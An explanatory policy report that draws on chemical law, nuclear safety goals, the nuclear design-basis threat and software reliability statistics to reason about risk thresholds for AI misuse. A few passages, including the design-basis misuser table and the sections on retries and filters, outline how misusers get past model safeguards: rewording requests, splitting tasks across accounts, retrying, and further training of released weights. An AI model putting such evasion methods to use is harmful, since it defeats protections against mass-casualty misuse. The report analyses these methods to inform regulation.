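The rule also depends on a workable definition of "new". TSCA extends the same review to significant new uses of existing chemicals, and EPA applied it to Inhance, a company that treats plastic containers with fluorine. The process unintentionally creates several long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. *What's New?*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, recounts that EPA declared that some of these presented an unreasonable risk and that others might, and ordered Inhance to stop making both groups. Inhance replied that it had used the process for decades. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit,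 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed that the use was not new and set the orders aside. AI developers revise their models often, so a duty that applied only to new models would lead to similar arguments about how large a revision must be to make a model new.

### Lead in gasoline and the sliding scale

The words "may" and "unreasonable" don't specify how probable a harm must be before a government controls its source. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) that the required probability depends on how bad the harm would be.

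The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA ordered yearly cuts in the lead content of gasoline, and the companies that made the lead additive sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of harm. Nobody could isolate the injuries that car exhaust caused, because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint. By five votes to four, the court held that a danger is a threat of harm and that EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone was hurt.

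The majority refused to attach a fixed probability to the word "endanger". It treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so that a small chance of a great harm could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small one. In the terms of expected harm, suppose that an agency acts whenever a product is expected to cause at least 10 deaths. The probability it needs is then 10 divided by the number of deaths in the event:

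| Deaths if the event happens | Probability that justifies action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The figures are invented, and the court gave no formula. It wanted agencies to judge each combination on its facts. A harm that was certain to occur might still be too trivial to justify regulation. The court also cited an earlier case of its own, in which the worst kind of reactor accident was so improbable that regulators had needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental impact statement.

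Those limits matter because the scale is easy to abuse. If the required probability keeps falling as the harm grows, anyone who wants to stop a product can do so by imagining a larger disaster. Tests and historical records are unlikely to distinguish a probability of one in 100 million from zero. The more-than-theoretical standard in the EHA case offers some protection because it requires facts that support the scenario before anyone multiplies its probability by its severity. For a model suspected of helping to make a pathogen, such facts might include its performance on the difficult laboratory steps, but the number of people a pandemic could kill would not be enough by itself.

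Congress endorsed the court's approach in 1977 by changing the law to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, instead of those that "will endanger" it.

### The *Benzene* case and significant risk

Four years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited precautionary regulation in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It had not established how many workers, if any, were being harmed by exposure at the old limit.

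The court struck down the new limit. Four of the nine justices reasoned that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk at the existing level. A fifth justice voted against OSHA on a constitutional ground. The four said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing benzene significant.

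These examples give limited guidance because they are a factor of a million apart, and the justices left it to OSHA to draw a line between them. OSHA later treated one death per thousand workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. The examples also use different units, one drink in the first and habitual exposure in the second. If 300 million people each drank four glasses of water a day, they would drink about 438 billion glasses a year, and at one death per billion glasses, about 438 of them would die. A risk that is negligible for each act can still kill many people if the act is repeated often enough. The same arithmetic applies to a model that answers billions of requests.

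Both examples involve death, so they vary the probability and hold the severity constant. The *Benzene* opinion therefore doesn't contradict the sliding scale in *Ethyl*, but it differs in how firmly it requires the agency to establish that a risk is significant. But the four justices did not require OSHA to calculate an exact probability, and they allowed it to use assumptions that erred towards protecting workers if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Marshall, dissenting for four justices, objected that scientists often cannot estimate the size of a risk even roughly. In such cases, he thought, the ruling would leave workers exposed to the danger until scientists could estimate it.

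His objection applies strongly to deliberate misuse, for which data are scarcer than they were for benzene. Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model, so a regulator that had to prove significant risk before restricting it would often fail, and so would a developer that had to prove the risk insignificant. With so little evidence, who bears the burden of proof may affect the outcome more than the level of the threshold. TSCA puts the burden on EPA for existing chemicals and, in effect, on the company for new ones.

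### Intentional misuse and the "conditions of use"

None of these cases involved anyone who meant to cause harm, though TSCA's text might seem to cover such people. EPA evaluates a chemical under its "conditions of use", which the Act defines as the circumstances in which somebody intends, knows or reasonably foresees that the chemical will be made, processed, distributed, used or discarded. EPA knows, for example, that some people inhale solvents to get high.

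EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Amended Toxic Substances Control Act* (2017) concedes that a literal reading of the Act's phrase "conditions of use" could include intentional misuse, such as inhalant abuse. But EPA decided that it generally would not consider misuse when choosing chemicals for evaluation or when evaluating them. It cited a Senate report saying the phrase was not meant to cover "intentional misuse", and warned that without such exclusions its evaluations would have no meaningful limit. That concern is reasonable, since EPA normally has three years for each evaluation and many household products can injure someone who deliberately misuses them.

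The exclusion has some gaps. EPA stated it in the explanation accompanying the 2017 rule, but the rule's own definition repeats the Act. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and when companies asked EPA to rule out misuse and illegal use, it replied that definite exclusions would be premature. Under a stricter interpretation, given in a National Law Review commentary, EPA leaves out intentional misuse even when it is reasonably foreseeable. EPA kept the definition of conditions of use when it revised the rule in 2024, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The testing provision refers to "use" rather than "conditions of use", so its wording doesn't clearly exclude misuse.

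Excluding abuse changes what a threshold measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a solvent kills one person a year in ordinary use and 30 through abuse, and that the limit is 10 deaths a year. An evaluation that excludes abuse counts one death, so the solvent passes. Neither lowering the limit to 5 nor gathering better evidence about the 30 deaths would change the result, because the evaluation doesn't count them. For most chemicals the exclusion does limited damage, since accidents and ordinary exposure account for much of the danger and other laws deal with poisoners. For an AI model whose main danger is deliberate misuse, it would leave out nearly all the harm the threshold was meant to catch. The EU's law on AI, by contrast, refers expressly to "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

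Even if misuse were included, it would still be necessary to decide which misuses a developer should foresee. EPA would not count a use merely because a few people on the internet claimed it was possible. It considers a use reasonably foreseen if the facts suggest that it is "not only possible but, over time under proper conditions, probable". For misuse, the answer depends on whether this test applies to attempts or successes. In the earlier expected-harm example, people made 10 attempts a year but succeeded only once a century, so attempts are easy to foresee but a success in any particular decade is improbable.

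### The methylene chloride ruling and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Since 2016, EPA has had to decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The Environmental Protection Network (2025), a group of former EPA staff, explains that once EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical enough that it no longer presents one. Recent disputes concern how EPA makes that finding.

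On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* describes it as the first appeals court ruling on such restrictions since the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). In 2020 EPA had examined 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk in 47. It later replaced those findings with a single judgment on the whole chemical, and in 2024 it moved to phase out all but 13 uses. The court held that EPA had to judge each use separately.

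According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the court also found that EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable, which turned the Act into a demand for zero risk. The court criticised EPA for basing each exposure limit on a single study and effectively ignoring conflicting ones. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA can no longer discount evidence in its files without a robust justification. The D.C. Circuit was less strict in *Ethyl*, where it let EPA draw a conclusion from many imperfect studies, none of them decisive.

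EPA (2025) had already proposed returning to separate findings for each use. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on November 4, 2026, and the rule was still pending on November 23, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026).

Judging each use separately makes it harder to ban a harmless use because of a dangerous one, but it can also let the total harm grow. If the limit for each kind of misuse were 10 expected deaths a year, a model that added 8 through each of four kinds would stay within every limit while adding 32 in total. A chemical manufacturer can stop selling for one purpose and continue for another, but a developer that publishes a model's weights releases it for every purpose at once. This is a good reason to judge the total as well.

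### How far the comparison with chemicals goes

Testing on reasonable suspicion would suit AI models well. EPA suspected EHA partly because similar chemicals had caused cancer in animals. A regulator could likewise order tests of a new model because an earlier one of similar design had given dangerous help. This comparison is less reliable if the new model is much more capable, but greater capability is usually a reason to test it.

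The principle that the maker pays for testing also applies to AI. TSCA makes companies that produce or process a chemical develop the data on its effects, and producers of the same chemical share the cost. AI developers can afford similar tests and have the best access to their models. However, TSCA separates the testing from the decision. The companies had to test EHA to EPA's standards and deadlines, and EPA would then decide whether to restrict it. By contrast, an AI developer that applies its own thresholds sets the test, runs it and judges the result.

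Toxicologists can use a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of a substance to the share of people or animals it harms, but misuse research has no such tool. In one of the EHA tests, animals received graduated doses for 90 days, and toxicologists can use such results to estimate the harm at the lower doses workers are exposed to. The estimate may be poor, but a chemical's effect at one dose is evidence of its effect at another. The risk from a model's help may not rise so smoothly. If an attack requires ten difficult steps and a model helps with nine, every attacker may still fail at the tenth. A slightly better model that also solves the tenth could raise the success rate from almost nothing to a dangerous level, and tests of the earlier model would have given little warning.

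Chemicals are also passive, so if 95% of workers wear effective gloves, skin exposure falls by roughly 95%. The court in the methylene chloride case could therefore reasonably require EPA to consider the protective equipment that workers actually use. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests gives less protection, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

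## How nuclear regulators limit accidents and prepare for attacks

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the risk that accidents at a plant may impose on people, and engineers calculate whether the plant stays within them. For attacks, regulators describe an attacker and require the plant to be able to defeat that attacker, mostly without estimating how likely an attack is. Deliberate misuse of an AI model is more like an attack than an accident, so AI developers may find the method for attacks more useful than the well-known numerical limits.

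### Numerical limits on accidents

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses the country's nuclear sites, uses two figures for the risk that an accident at a site will kill a particular person outside it in a given year. It generally treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures measure the risk to an individual, not the chance that an accident happens. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, an arrangement that Koessler and colleagues describe for many industries. British regulators tolerate a higher risk for workers, up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

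A limit on the risk to each person does not limit the total harm. If each person's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is one death per decade among 1,000 people, but 100 deaths a year among a million. The British regulator therefore has separate targets for the chance of an accident that kills 100 people or more, with an upper target of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower one of 1 in 10 million a year.

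In the United States, the NRC adopted safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals come to roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The goals guide the NRC's own rule-making, and a plant does not lose its licence by missing them. Both goals also move with their baselines, so the goal for prompt deaths becomes looser if more people die in car crashes.

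Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and where people live, so the NRC's staff usually work with events inside the plant. They compare designs against benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. If such a release had a 3% chance of killing a given neighbour, that person's risk would be 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the goal of 5 in 10 million. Core damage stands in for deaths much as a capability threshold stands in for risk from an AI model, but nuclear engineers can show the calculation that connects core damage to deaths.

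### Multiplying along an event tree

Engineers estimate these frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something that goes wrong, list the systems that should respond, and draw a branch for the success or failure of each. The result is an event tree. To find how often a path through the tree occurs, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each later failure. In this invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply about once in 20 years:

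| Event | Probability, given the events above | Frequency of getting this far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | | 1 in 20 |
| The emergency diesel generators fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails, and the core is damaged | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The containment building leaks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The engineers do the same for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. They can estimate many of the probabilities from records, because operators regularly test equipment such as diesel generators and hundreds of reactors use similar parts.

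The multiplication works only if each probability takes account of the earlier failures. Suppose one power loss in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both the generators and the pump. That path alone has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the figure in the table for core damage. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core melting, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The designs differ too much for a close comparison with the American figure of 1 in 10,000, but the record gives some reason to suspect that the calculations leave out shared causes.

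An attacker makes failures coincide on purpose. Someone who blows up the generators will try to destroy the pump as well, so the probability of each failure may approach 1. The frequency of core damage then depends mainly on how often people attack, and there is almost no record of that. Security teams can still use event trees to decide what to guard, because the trees show which combinations of equipment a saboteur would have to destroy. The NRC calls such a combination a target set.

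American regulators are giving these calculations a larger role. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), risk assessment largely complements the older licensing rules but is central to Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved in March 2026. Under Part 53, risk assessment informs security planning, emergency planning and the classification of equipment. The NRC has separately proposed adding definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to its rules, under a heading that refers to "determinate and data-backed thresholds".

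### The design-basis threat, from intelligence to mock attacks

The NRC bases its description of the attacker, the design-basis threat, on intelligence about what attackers have done and could do. The Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) recounts how the description grew. The NRC wrote the first version in 1977, without an order from Congress, and it covered individuals or groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the first World Trade Center bombing, the NRC added a vehicle bomb and a four-wheel-drive vehicle carrying attackers and their equipment. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, it secretly ordered further improvements, and in 2005 Congress gave it twelve factors to consider in a revision. The 2007 version includes several teams using different entrances, attackers willing to die, bombs carried by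 boat, and cyberattacks. The public rule lists these kinds of attack but omits the number of attackers and the details of their weapons.

The NRC decides what belongs in the description by considering whether a threat is credible and whether a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against it. It roughly judges likelihood when assessing credibility, but doesn't assign a probability. It has also deliberately avoided defining the standard precisely, to keep its flexibility.

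The operator then has to protect the plant with barriers, detectors and armed guards. The guards must be able to detect the attackers described in the design-basis threat, assess what they are doing, intercept them and stop them. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require "high assurance" that this protection will work, but the NRC has never defined that phrase as a numerical probability. In 2016 the commissioners decided that it means the same as the "reasonable assurance" in rules on accidents, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The NRC has also interpreted its rules to mean that the operator must defend the plant against this threat with its own resources, without counting on help from local, state or federal police.

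Mock attacks test whether the guards can do this. In these "force-on-force" exercises, a team plays the attackers with equipment like that used in laser tag and tries to simulate destroying enough safety equipment to stop the reactor from being cooled. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports the results in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998, 57 of the 68 plants then operating had undergone an exercise, and at 27 of them (47%) the guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown. The owners knew the test was coming, so they had strengthened their security beforehand. About 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year.

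Like the attack study at Diablo Canyon, these exercises don't estimate how many people will attempt an attack. Passing one exercise is also weak evidence that the guards are reliable, since guards who would lose to the same attackers one time in ten would still pass 90% of the time. Failures are more informative because they can expose weaknesses that nobody had thought to put on a checklist.

The results depend on who runs the test. In the 1990s exercises, the NRC chose the scenarios and supplied the attackers, with help from contractors who had served in US special forces. Lyman recounts that the industry disliked the results and pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did in the summer of 1998. The programme's leader, David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL, objected internally. The dispute reached the press, and the NRC restored the exercises. The industry then proposed to run its own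 exercises while the NRC watched. The NRC was close to agreeing when the September 11 attacks made any weakening of security unpopular, and in 2005 Congress required an NRC-run exercise at each plant every three years.

In April 2026 the commissioners accepted a version of the industry's idea. The NRC will keep running the exercises until 2028, and then plants will run their own while the NRC observes. Lyman considers the change legally dubious. The Turkish news report *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* (Habertürk) gives the commission's defence, which is that the change reflects the strong security plants already have, that its oversight will be independent, and that replacing a pass-or-fail test with a training exercise will greatly reduce worries about conflicts of interest. An operator has less reason to rig an exercise it cannot fail, but such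 an exercise is also much weaker evidence that the plant could defeat the attacker in the description.

### Attackers whom the operator need not defeat

Under 10 CFR 50.13, an operator does not have to protect a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person", however dangerous that enemy is. Nor does it have to protect the plant against the effects of American defence weapons. The rule arose from a 1960s dispute over whether reactors near Cuba should be able to survive missiles, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1968. The NRC's predecessor had argued that designing a reactor to withstand the whole modern arsenal was impracticable, and that the country as a whole shares the risk of enemy attack and relies on its armed forces for protection.

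The nuclear industry later argued that the same rule excused it from defending against vehicle bombs. The NRC disagreed, because an operator can build a vehicle barrier, though it cannot shoot down a missile. In practice, an operator's duty depends on the means available to it. The NRC explained in 2007 that the design-basis threat is based on attackers' capabilities, regardless of who sponsors them.

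In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California group, petitioned the NRC to require defences against attackers as strong as those of September 11, including by air. It proposed surrounding key buildings with steel beams and netting, a structure it called "beamhenge". The NRC left air attack out of its 2007 description of the threats plants must defend against, and rejected the petition. It said the public was still adequately protected because other federal agencies would prevent most such attacks and measures already in place at the plants would limit the damage from one that succeeded. Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the decision in court.

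The Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC, two to one. The majority reasoned that an airliner used as a weapon was more like a missile than a truck. Guards can fight people who drive a truck through a fence, but an air crash leaves no attackers to fight, and stopping the plane first would require anti-aircraft weapons that private guards do not have. The majority also thought that the government can control air traffic more easily than road traffic, because there are fewer aircraft and agencies monitor them closely. Earlier cases had established that "adequate protection" allows some risk. Because the NRC had excluded air attack from the description, it did not have to consider passive defences such as the netting.

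Judge Thomas accepted that the NRC could limit the operator's duty to threats a private force could reasonably defend against, but he dissented because he found no adequate explanation for excluding air attacks. The NRC relied on its own studies, which it said showed that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous radioactivity. The court never saw those studies, even in redacted form. The studies in the public record indicated greater danger. According to one, even a light aircraft striking a plant's control building could cause a meltdown, and the NRC had found a substantial chance that a crash would do catastrophic damage to a pool of spent fuel. The NRC had not mentioned these contrary studies. Thomas also asked why passive barriers were essential against truck bombs but not worth considering against airliners.

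As his last point shows, the "reasonable expectation" test is a sensible way to decide who should fight an attacker but a poor way to decide whether a plant should be able to survive an attack, because an operator who cannot stop an aircraft can still strengthen a wall. The NRC accepted part of this in 2009, when it required designers of new reactors to assess how their designs would cope with the impact of a large airliner. However, it presented the requirement as an extra margin of safety and kept air attack outside the design-basis threat. The NRC may weigh cost when it adds protection beyond what it considers adequate, but not when it decides what is adequate.

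### The security rule proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to rewrite much of this system. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules, following the commissioners' 2016 decision. More importantly, it would change what guards must prevent, from significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to a release of radioactivity that exceeds certain dose limits outside the plant. For existing reactors, the main limit is 25 rem over two hours to a person at the edge of the controlled area.

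Operators that choose the new objective would look for "achievable" target sets, which are combinations of equipment that the described attacker could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above the limit. A plant that had none, even without counting guards, alarms or emergency action by staff, would be exempt from most of the physical security requirements, though rules on matters such as cybersecurity would still apply. A plant that had none only because of those measures would have to keep them working. Any plant with an achievable target set would need the full programme. Similarly, an AI model would need few protections if it could not help a capable attacker even with them removed, but it would need reliable filters if it was safe only because of them.

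The proposal would also abolish the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let operators rely partly or, with the commission's prior approval, wholly on police. Guards would do two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each would join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to drug testing and other rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily future savings are discounted.

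The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives several reasons for its proposed changes to security requirements. A presidential order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". Its officials also argue that detailed rules work poorly for old plants and even worse for new designs, since some new reactors do not have a conventional core. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the new ones would not compromise security.

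In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman and his colleagues at the Union of Concerned Scientists object that, under the proposed changes, guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radioactivity than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They also argue that local police have other duties, might arrive late, and lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. But they welcome stricter protection for some uranium fuels that terrorists might want for a bomb.

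The NRC anticipates the point about meltdowns by stating that existing reactors would comply if they kept preventing core damage. This is true but does not answer the objection, because an operator could also choose the new objective and do less. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, yet the highest dose to anyone nearby was probably below 1 rem, so a similar event caused by saboteurs would fall well within the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit's purpose. If its only purpose is to protect neighbours from radiation, the new objective measures the harm more directly. But it also removes a margin for error, because guards who aim to prevent any meltdown do not need to trust a calculation of how much radioactivity would escape.

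Public comments on the proposed security rule closed on July 27, 2026. The presidential order called for final rules within 18 months, or by November 23, 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The commission's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave the same date for the security rule, but by May the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed publication for January 11, 2027. Lyman still described the rule as a proposal in September. The existing requirements stay in force until a final version takes effect.

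### Should AI meet the limits that other dangerous technologies meet?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI should have to meet established safety limits. They write about AI in weapons, military decision-making and critical infrastructure, but part of their argument also applies to misuse. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk of death from nuclear power should be at most 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the same as the upper British figure. He also held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

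Khlaaf and West contend that AI companies have taken over that decision. The companies choose how much risk to tolerate, justify the choice by a supposed arms race with China, and use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. Khlaaf and West argue that a general-purpose model that becomes part of a weapon or a power grid should meet the limits that already apply to those systems. They also reject the idea that a model is safe enough if it makes mistakes no more often than a person, because models fail in different and less predictable ways.

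Language models lack the known failure modes and decades of operating data that reactors have. Engineers can fill in an event tree for a reactor because they know how a pump fails and how often. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model can go wrong, and a new version may behave differently from the last. A developer could not prove a failure rate as low as aviation's one in a billion.

This reply is about whether anyone can prove that a model meets the limit, and it gives no reason to change the limit. If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, safety engineers usually conclude that it should not control one. The reply is more persuasive for deliberate misuse, because nobody knows how often people will attack. Nuclear regulators do not know this either, so the problem has little to do with the novelty of AI. A rule requiring a developer to prove that the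 yearly risk of death from misuse is below 1 in a million would demand a calculation that the NRC does not require for attacks on reactors.

The nuclear limits would also need changing to suit a model available everywhere. A reactor mainly endangers people nearby, so a low risk to each of them keeps the total low. If a model exposed all 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death each year, it would meet the lower British figure and still be expected to kill 8,000 people a year. A limit for AI would also have to cover the total risk, as the British targets for large accidents do.

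Khlaaf and West make a stronger case about who should decide. The NRC does not let operators choose the attacker they must defeat. Several AI developers name the kinds of people they worry about, such as novices or well-funded groups, but they write those descriptions themselves.

### A design-basis misuser for an AI model

A regulator could describe a design-basis misuser in the same way. The table gives one possible description, with invented figures, for a model that might help someone make a chemical weapon:

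| Feature | At a nuclear site | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Sabotage that releases radioactivity | A chemical attack that could kill many people |
| People and skills | A team trained to fight | Three people, one with a chemistry degree |
| Resources | Weapons, vehicles and explosives | $50,000, six months and a small laboratory |
| Access | Possible help from an insider | 100 accounts, or a copy of the weights if they are public |
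| Methods | Several entrances at once, with a cyberattack | Rewording requests, splitting a task among accounts and further training |
| Outside the operator's duty | A foreign military | A foreign intelligence service |
| Defeat | No core damage | The team gets no further than a similar team without the model |

The entry on defeat matters most because the team may need only a single answer. Testers would have to play the misuser long enough to find that answer, using methods the developer had not chosen. They would also need a comparison group to measure uplift. Since small differences between groups can arise by chance, the regulator would have to specify how much additional progress counts as a failure.

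The description would spare the developer from estimating how many such people exist, but the regulator would still have to judge likelihood. It would have to decide that three people with $50,000 are a credible threat and that thirty people with $50 million are either not credible or someone else's responsibility. When the NRC excluded air attack, it could point to agencies that monitor aircraft and to walls and emergency measures at the plants. An AI regulator that excluded intelligence services because no company could resist them would have to check that some other body was actually guarding against them.

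An attack on a nuclear plant also happens at one place, where guards can respond as it unfolds. A hosted model may face thousands of attempts at once, so the regulator would have to test whether the protections hold against all of them together. Many of those attempts would cost the attackers almost nothing, and attackers who failed would not necessarily be arrested.

For open-weight models, the description would also have to cover future misusers. The NRC added truck bombs to its description in 1994 and boats in 2007, and operators responded with new barriers and more guards. A developer can't add protections in this way after an open release, so the description would have to cover the strongest misuser the regulator expected over all the years people might use the model, including any advantage from better tools developed after the release.

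## What software testing can show about the upper limit of a risk

A developer who cannot measure a risk may still be able to show that it is below some level. A bounding estimate is a deliberately high figure that the developer argues the true risk does not exceed. If that figure is within the limit, nobody needs the exact value, just as a driver doesn't need to weigh a car before crossing a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes.

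In July 2026 the NRC won a case partly on this argument. Two years earlier it had revised the general environmental statement it uses when nuclear plants renew their licences. The statement classed the expected harm from severe accidents, which badly damage a reactor's core, as small at all plants, so applicants would not normally have to study it again. The environmental groups Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club sued because they thought the NRC had not properly allowed for ageing parts, or for the storms and floods that climate change is making worse.

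The D.C. Circuit upheld the statement in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). In 1996 the NRC had made a deliberately high estimate of the probability of severe accidents multiplied by their consequences, and had judged even that to be small. Its newer estimates, which drew on licence applications since then, averaged about 120 times lower. The NRC expected other factors to raise the risk four- or fivefold, which would still leave it about 24 times below the 1996 estimate or lower. The groups offered no estimate of how much climate change would add, and the court thought gradual ageing was unlikely to change the result.

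The court said the margin alone did not settle the case. It also relied on rules that require operators to manage ageing and on the NRC's continuing oversight. In 2012 the court had rejected an NRC finding about leaks from spent-fuel pools because the NRC had pointed to its compliance programme instead of analysing future leaks.

Ageing would threaten the NRC's conclusion only if it multiplied the expected harm by more than 100, which is hard to imagine for parts that engineers monitor. An attacker could easily exceed that factor. In the invented event tree, a saboteur who disabled every safeguard would make a release after a power loss 50,000 times more likely.

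AI developers have nothing like the NRC's 1996 estimate. Those who write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability admit they have no upper limit on the risk that is below the level that matters. The obvious way to get such a limit is to test the model many times and count the failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a tester sends a model n harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If it fails on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

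(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, only about one tester in 20 would see no failures in 1,000 trials. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials cannot establish that.

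A bound of 0.3% is weak for a popular product, because it allows for 3,000 failures if a million harmful requests arrive after release. Lowering that to one failure would take three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and if the developer then changes the model to fix the fault, the earlier trials were run on a different model.

Such tests cannot practically show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

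In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the levels such software needs. They also examined reliability growth models as one way to shorten the tests. These models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they too required an excessive amount of testing.

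Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can still work when another fails. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both fail together in one hour out of 10 billion. But if a mistake shared by both teams makes both versions fail together in one hour out of a million, the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a filter by the failure rate of the model's own refusals makes the same assumption, but one rewording of a request may get past both.

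Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using a wider range of evidence that included a system's structure and the quality of its engineering. They found that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind, but still not one strong enough for the levels in question. As they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their paper grew out of discussions about requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. Regulators and customers had set this limit even though nobody could show that a product had met it.

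### Adding other evidence to the tests

Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to combine test results with other evidence without overstating what they support. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and revises those probabilities after the tests. Few assessors could say how much more likely they find a rate of one in 7 million than one in 8 million. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the conservative method requires only the beliefs that an assessor can justify. It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

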